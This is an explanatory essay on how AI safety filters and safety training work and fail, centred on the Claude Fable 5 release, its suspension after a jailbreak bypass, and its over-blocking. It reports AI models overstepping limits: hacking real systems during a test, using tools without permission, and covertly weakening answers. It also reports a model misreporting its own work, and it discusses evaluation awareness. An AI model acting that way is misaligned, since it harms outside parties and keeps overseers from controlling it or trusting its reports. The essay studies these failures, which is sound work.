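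Training data probably explains much of the language gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard reports coverage of 119 languages, but that multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English examples. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model for Southeast Asia whose largest version varied by less than one point between the region's languages. Its smallest version averaged 79.4 on the cultural requests, against 59.8 for Microsoft's commercial filter. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), the best models scored above 97 out of 100 in English but lower in African languages.

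### Why most flags are false alarms

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, two thirds of the flags were false. That share is far higher when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that a service handles ten million conversations, 100 of them harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, the refusal rate in the 2026 paper.

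- Harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmful conversations missed: 5
- Harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are false: 5,000 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 98%

The figure of 100 is made up, and the 95% comes from automated tests of the older system, so this calculation doesn't describe any real service. The paper's 0.05% covers all refused traffic, so it may include a few requests that were rightly refused. But small changes to these numbers wouldn't change the result. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

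The same calculation shows how much the false-positive rate matters. The last row uses Qwen3Guard-8B's error rate on Young's harmless prompts:

| Harmless conversations flagged | False flags in ten million conversations | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Anthropic, 2026) | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% (Anthropic, 2025) | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 8.8% (Qwen3Guard-8B) | 880,000 | 95 | 0.01% |

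The last row is somewhat unfair, because a general guard model looks for many more kinds of harm, and more than 100 conversations in ten million would contain one of them. But even if 10,000 did, about 99% of the model's flags would be false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only stops one answer, 5,000 mistaken interruptions in ten million conversations may be justified to block 95 dangerous ones. If the company closed the account or called the police, it would be wrong about 98 times out of 100. The company could have people review the flags first, which is feasible for 5,095 conversations but hardly for 880,000.

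The false alarms won't be spread evenly either. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Suppose one conversation in 100 is about chemistry or biology, and all 5,000 false flags occur in those 100,000 conversations. The average user would almost never be wrongly blocked, but people asking about chemistry or biology would lose one conversation in 20. Complaints like these can lead a company to loosen its filter. Anthropic did so in August 2026, cutting biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

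## How is safety trained into a model, and where does it fail?

Developers train a model to behave safely by showing it good answers, scoring the answers it then writes, and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's own comparison, a method from 2025 made answers safer and more useful. But training can still fail in situations nobody thought to include. Developers can't find those failures by reading the finished model, so they have to test for them.

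### From examples to a reward

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good replies to thousands of requests, and the company trains its model to predict those replies, just as the model learned to predict ordinary text. If the replies to questions about painkillers all mention the maximum dose, the model will tend to mention it too, even for painkillers that weren't in the examples.

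Examples don't tell the model how bad its own mistakes are, so developers add ratings. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program called a reward model learns to give any reply a score. In the usual version, the scores have to fit this formula:

probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = σ(score of A − score of B)

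Here σ is the same squeezing function that a probe uses. A reply that scores 2 should beat one that scores 0.5 about 82% of the time. If raters choose it less often, the procedure moves the two scores closer together.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure changes the model's numbers slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats many times. If raters preferred refusals over poison recipes, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training. Developers have to test how similar a request must be for the model to refuse it.

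OpenAI and Anthropic both published versions of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 2022. Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares replies against a list of written principles and supplies ratings that people would otherwise have to give. (Those principles shape the model itself. The constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers is a separate document, used to build a filter.)

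OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out a weakness in both methods. The developer uses its written rules only to produce the ratings, so the model has to infer the rules from those ratings.

### Training on the written rules

Deliberative alignment trains the model on the text of the rules as well. It is designed for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI describes the procedure in four steps:

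1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety material.
2. Give it safety-related requests along with the relevant section of the rules, and record its reasoning and its answers. A reward model that also has the rules filters out the bad ones.
3. Delete the rules from these records and train the model on what remains, which is the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has the rules to score new answers.

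Deleting the rules in step 3 matters most. The recorded reasoning still cites them, so the model can predict that reasoning well only if it has learned them. After training, it can recall the relevant rule when a request comes in. Nobody has to write the example answers by hand, so extending the method to new rules takes much less work.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for help hiding payments from the police. In its chain of thought, the model works out what the user wants, identifies the disguise as a trick, cites the rule against assisting wrongdoing and concludes that it should decline.

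OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Improving both matters because a company can improve either one alone by making its model refuse more or less often. But the other three models answered without a long chain of thought, so the comparison doesn't show how much of o1's advantage came from learning the rules and how much came from having time to reason.

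### One question, three safeguards

Under deliberative alignment, the model still had to choose between complying and refusing. That works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, gives the example of someone asking for the exact electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. The person could be a fireworks technician or could be building a bomb.

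OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, gave a full answer with recommended components when the question read like an engineering exercise. When the researchers asked for the same information with a blunt "tell me how", o3 refused in one sentence. The model can therefore refuse a technician who writes bluntly but give a bomb-maker a full answer if the question is worded like an engineer's.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test a filter on this question, but it is easy to work out what one would do. An output filter scores the drafted answer, and the draft contains the same details however politely the user asked, so the wording of the question should matter less. If the score passes the threshold, the technician gets a stock message and loses any safety advice in the draft along with the dangerous details. If it doesn't, the bomb-maker gets the lot. The filter can't rewrite the answer to keep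 the advice and drop the details. (The company could send the question to a less capable model, but that only helps if the weaker model answers it well.)

GPT-5, trained with safe completions, declined to give the details and explained why. It then pointed to the fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and the need to work under a licensed professional, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. A real technician could use most of that but would still have to get the numbers elsewhere, which is a smaller drawback than a flat refusal.

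To produce answers like this, OpenAI changed both the examples and the reward. The examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

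An answer can count as helpful even if it doesn't give users what they asked for, provided it offers a useful alternative. These scores for the fireworks question are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Guidance with a little too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance and where to get the rest | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

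OpenAI multiplies the two scores, so the full details earn nothing, however useful they are. If it added the scores instead, the full details would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

But the slightly unsafe answer gets four times the reward of the bare refusal. If a model hasn't yet learned to write good general guidance, this reward will push it towards giving a little too much detail. That fits one of OpenAI's controlled comparisons, in which the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. They don't link these failures to the reward formula, so the reward explanation is only a plausible guess.

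OpenAI also rewrote the rules that the graders apply. Graders used to check whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now they check whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Stated intent still matters, so the model should refuse even a general question from someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

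Both graders receive the request and the final answer, the same information an exchange classifier gets. But a filter checks every answer before the user receives it, while these graders score only answers written during training, so the model has to generalize from those scores to requests the graders never saw.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model identically, except that one had refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is closer to what users experienced, but the two models differed in many ways besides safety training.

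The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illegal activity, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the rest.

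The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where the controlled safe-completion model scored more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 3. A model trained to add alternatives to its refusals was almost bound to score higher.

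OpenAI also hired people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts, without showing them its rules:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: chosen as more helpful | 32% | 56% |

(The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100% because reviewers could call a tie.)

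The reviewers' ratings are better evidence than the automatic grades because the reviewers applied their own standards, not the ones OpenAI had trained the model to meet. The gain in helpfulness is large. The training method alone improved safety by only 3 percentage points, and reviewers still rated one answer in ten unsafe.

The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader judged that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, safe completions improved helpfulness by about half a point but left safety unchanged, so some of GPT-5's advantage in biology probably came from its other improvements.

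These results don't measure how the models would do against a determined attacker, because the prompts came from ordinary traffic and the researchers didn't keep rephrasing a request until something worked, as Anthropic's paid red-teamers did.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes another way to get constructive answers. Its method makes refusals more explanatory without changing which requests the model refuses. This would suit a developer who thinks a model shouldn't give even general guidance on some subjects.

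### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Deliberative alignment and safe completions both work on a model that has already learned from text, some of it dangerous. A developer can also remove the dangerous text before training starts. This is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can run these models without a filter, so any lasting protection has to be in the model.

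*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its filter for training data resembles the ones companies put around chatbots. A keyword list flags any document containing at least two of its terms, and a classifier can then examine the flagged documents. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

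The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One was trained on all the data. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main dataset. For another version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training to clear some of the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%.

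Users wouldn't tolerate a filter that wrongly blocked 5% of a chatbot's conversations. A false positive in training data removes only one document out of hundreds of millions, and the researchers found no net loss of ability outside biology. They could therefore remove far more than necessary. However, they warn that losing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

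To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. The public version of this test turned out to be easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% right, when random guessing would get 25%. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately without having the others to compare it with. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions they did better than the unfiltered model at not knowing the answers, but a method applied after pretraining, called circuit breaking, did better still. (It trains the model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material.)

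The filtered models' main advantage was durability. They still lacked most of the filtered-out knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million word fragments of related biology text. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They also note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, although finding good training material might be harder.

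A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question. That is a serious limitation for a chatbot that can search the web, though a user with the same search engine could find the passage without the chatbot's help. Circuit breaking was much better than filtering at preventing models from using supplied information, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood the strongest attack the team tried.

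Filtering training data seems to remove knowledge but not tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise information to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so removing examples doesn't remove the tendency. Specialist facts, by contrast, appear in only a small share of documents. If this explanation is right, filtering could keep a model from learning how to make a nerve agent but couldn't make it honest.

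The models were small even for 2025, and they weren't chatbots. The team stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached 50% on the public test, only slightly better than always picking the longest answer. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained, and we can't learn from models this weak whether it would.

The researchers also tried training on deliberately false biology, expecting it to make the models even harder to retrain. It didn't help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that resembled biology taught the models to guess better on the test.

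By the time of O'Brien and colleagues' study, several large AI companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but according to the study, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

### Where training falls short

Safety training prepares a model for the situations its developers thought of. o3's two answers about fireworks show how a slight change of wording can affect a model's response. When a model works as an agent, its situation can differ much more from those its developers considered, because it may take hundreds of actions that nobody specifically asked for.

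Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such case. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a standard security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

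The filters that Anthropic normally uses against cyber misuse were switched off for the test, so the result shows fairly directly what training alone achieved. But the exercise was unusual in calling for hacking, so the 21% figure is little evidence of how the model behaves in an office. The model had permission to break into something, but it didn't stop where it should have. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't obviously teach it where to stop during a task it is allowed to do.

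In four similar incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, but they had a partial excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in an outside partner's test environment, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because the search had overlooked some transcripts from tests with internet access. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

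The wider search suggests that such behaviour is rare overall. But most of the transcripts searched probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar, so they can't show how often it would misbehave if it had the chance.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on its operational security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents about its models, but its training hadn't removed them.

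Training may change a model only superficially, even when its behaviour looks right. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that later training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. The model keeps the dangerous knowledge but learns not to use it. If that is right, some trained-in safety is more like an add-on layer than its name suggests, and further training can undo it, sometimes by accident.

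Newer safety training methods may go deeper, but they don't necessarily remove unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes such behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, the model as it was before safety training.

Safety can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Zeff (2026) reported the reasons in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who co-wrote the deliberative alignment and safe-completions papers. The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside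 tools and services when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). To the credit of its testing, the company caught the problem and gave up a release because of it. It is harder to say what went wrong in training. OpenAI had several years' experience with these methods, and some of the people who invented them, but it still produced a more capable model that was less honest than the last one.

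### Inspecting a web page and inspecting a model

If the clothing shop's shade buttons have no names, a developer can find the line of code for each button, add a name such as "Harbour", "Ink" or "Slate", and check the result with a screen reader. Everyone involved understands why this works, and the repair is unlikely to break the checkout page.

Nobody can fix a model that misreports its own work by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that also produce everything else the model does. More training might fix the misreporting, or might teach the model to misreport in ways that the tests don't catch. A probe can detect some patterns in a model's activations, but nobody can yet inspect a whole model and confirm that it is safe.

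That leaves testing, and a clean result proves less than one might expect. If a model really fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 9,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in 3,000. Over ten million conversations, that would be more than 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

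The second assumption is in doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Because it cannot establish this by inspecting a model directly, it bases the argument on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how these models were trained, and tests of the finished models.

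METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

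METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions were unchanged. The review is one group's judgement, but METR had little reason to be harsher than the evidence required.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already based part of its reassurance on limited capability. That reassurance can't last if each model is more capable than the one before. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the related danger that AI might speed up AI research itself. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data this time. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July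 models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

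## What did Claude Fable 5 show about relying on filters?

Filters let Anthropic offer the public a model it considered too dangerous to release without them, and the company fixed a reported weakness in less than three weeks. But the report of that weakness helped prompt a government order that took the model away from everyone. The filters also diverted many harmless requests from biologists and security workers to a weaker model.

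### One model, two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend critical software, access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 Anthropic released a successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model and that the names mark the difference in safeguards.

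Fable 5's classifiers extend Anthropic's earlier ones. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which here means collecting Claude's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier fires, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A false positive therefore does much less harm than it would if it led to a refusal. A nurse asking about a dangerous dose would still get an answer, from what had been Anthropic's best public model until that day.

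Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, any consistent difference between them on the same task must come from the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber skills of any model. The filters therefore evidently provided most of the protection against undisguised requests.

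We can learn less from this case about determined attackers. Besides its filters, Fable 5 had safety training, and Anthropic analysed past traffic for signs of misuse and kept all of it for 30 days. If nobody does serious harm with Fable 5, the filters, the training or the monitoring could be the reason. Mythos 5 isn't a fair comparison on this point either, because Anthropic chose its users.

In tests before the release, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first session.

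### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a made-up example, a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, and dangerous ones normally score above 0.7. If the filter blocks only requests above 0.7, an attacker can get an answer by rewording a request so that its score drops from 0.75 to 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block the reworded request, but also every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

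After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
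| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The second row covers the daily work of many security professionals. Anthropic says legitimate work here differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, since anyone can claim to have a client's permission. Anthropic therefore blocked the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. We would expect this kind of failure if add-on layers fall short because they lack information.

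### Suspension and return

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call about something else, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Decoder, executives from other technology companies had also raised concerns, and Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily. An earlier Fortune (2026) story reported that the government also feared unauthorised Chinese access.

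The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

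During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

The 99% figure applies to one known method, so it doesn't predict how the classifier will do against the next one. Even for that method, an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

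1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic says whatever still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Whoever monitors the traffic might also notice a hundred similar attempts, which is a good reason to have monitoring as well as a filter.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had made the filter stricter to get the model back, so programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute got more fallbacks.

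### How serious was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

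If that is right, the filter added very little protection here, because a user whose request it blocked would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. Opus does have its own safeguards, though.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, largely agreed. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI.

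The government's case is harder to judge because its letter gave no details. But even a bypass that only gets a fairly harmless request through can reveal a weakness in the filter, because a related method might work for a dangerous request. Anthropic answers that the safety margin exists to absorb such attacks, and that the jailbreaks reported so far had not reached the core harmful behaviour. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

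That is reassuring, although it is Anthropic's account of the center's opinion. A large safety margin also creates a problem. If a company deliberately blocks harmless requests, anyone who gets an answer to one has technically broken its safeguards. Officials who hear of a bypass can't easily tell whether it exposed something dangerous or only got help with an ordinary debugging task. Anthropic had also spent months telling people how dangerous this class of model was, which gave officials reason to assume that a bypass was dangerous.

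Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the suspension, argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the AI Security Institute's record supports the point. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious than narrow bypasses, in every system it had tested. A government that wants the power to withdraw a model needs some way to decide which bypasses are serious enough to justify doing so.

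Anthropic proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Assessors would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
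- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. But if the first score is zero, the finding is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

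The Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 too, by Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the scale supports Anthropic's side. Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds is still sensible, since attackers will use whatever tool is easiest. The weakness is that the baseline includes other companies' models, so the same leak gets a lower score as those models improve. If several companies release models with similar skills and similar vulnerabilities, each can point to the others and call its own leak harmless, even though attackers have more help than before.

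### Who paid for the filter's imprecision?

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers it described in January refused 0.05% of traffic. A session can contain many requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. At a 5% rate, 500,000 of every ten million sessions would involve a fallback.

Biologists would have hit these fallbacks constantly at first, because the filter sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports complaints from security researchers that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered the filter. On launch day, the developer Willison (2026) noted in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that the safeguards triggered often enough for Anthropic to have added new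 ways to handle them in its API. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy".

Something the user never typed can also trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A programmer with an old security report in the project folder could trigger one while asking about something else. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same material may trigger the filter again. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when Fable has written nothing, including those blocked by the biology classifier. Anthropic says these charges disrupt coordinated attacks and apply where false positives are rarest, but some users still pay for requests blocked by mistake.

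Other drawbacks affected customers whether or not the filter was triggered. Anthropic had previously agreed not to store some businesses' data, but for Fable 5 it required 30-day retention, partly to investigate new jailbreaks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for business customers, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become related.

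#### The biology rewrite

Anthropic blocked so much biology because its models had a skill that could help someone design a dangerous virus. In its tests, Mythos-class models did better than specialised software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Legitimate work can also look alarming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

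On August 7 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. With advice from experts, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework.

The fallbacks that remained after the 85% fall weren't spread evenly. The filter still diverted virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic continued to advise against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure measures only how much less the filter diverted, and a company could get the same result by switching the filter off for most users. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rates from before and after the change.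 Without them, we can't tell how much of the fall came from more accurate filtering and how much from accepting more risk.

#### A restriction that users couldn't detect

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with work such as building the infrastructure for training large AI models. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling users, whereas other restrictions blocked the request or switched models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic.

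AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Its help page now lists frontier research among the requests that can cause a visible fallback.

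Quietly weakening answers was a problem even though it affected a small share of traffic. A user who gets a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another product, but one who doesn't may build on the weakened answer, much as a blind visitor may trust an overlay's wrong description of a picture. Anthropic would also have had trouble finding false positives, because users can't report the ones they don't know about.

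### Was it worth it?

Without the filters, Anthropic would probably have waited longer to release a model this capable to the public. It estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier alone would have taken weeks or months. In the meantime, programmers and analysts got a model that performed like Mythos 5 in the great majority of their sessions. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took a day to complete a migration of its code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

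The separate layer also made the correction quick, because Anthropic only had to retrain a small classifier. A filter for dangerous topics wouldn't have helped with the fault in OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was in the model's honesty about its own work.

The public and restricted products were the same model, which made the release possible but also fragile, because anyone who doubted the filters had reason to think the public had the restricted product. Anthropic had other defences and said so repeatedly, but these did not prevent the suspension. Whether or not the government overreacted, customers lost a tool they had started to rely on. Most had never asked it about security, and none could inspect or repair the filter.

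On balance, I would count the filter as a success at letting people use the model for ordinary work.

The evidence that it would stop a capable attacker is weaker, because nobody outside Anthropic can separate its effect from the effects of the other defences.

### Later versions

Anthropic kept the design in Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and again reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It also repeats the 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August rewrite. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

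On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. Because the two share one model, comparing them shows the filter's effect much more clearly than comparing two different products would.

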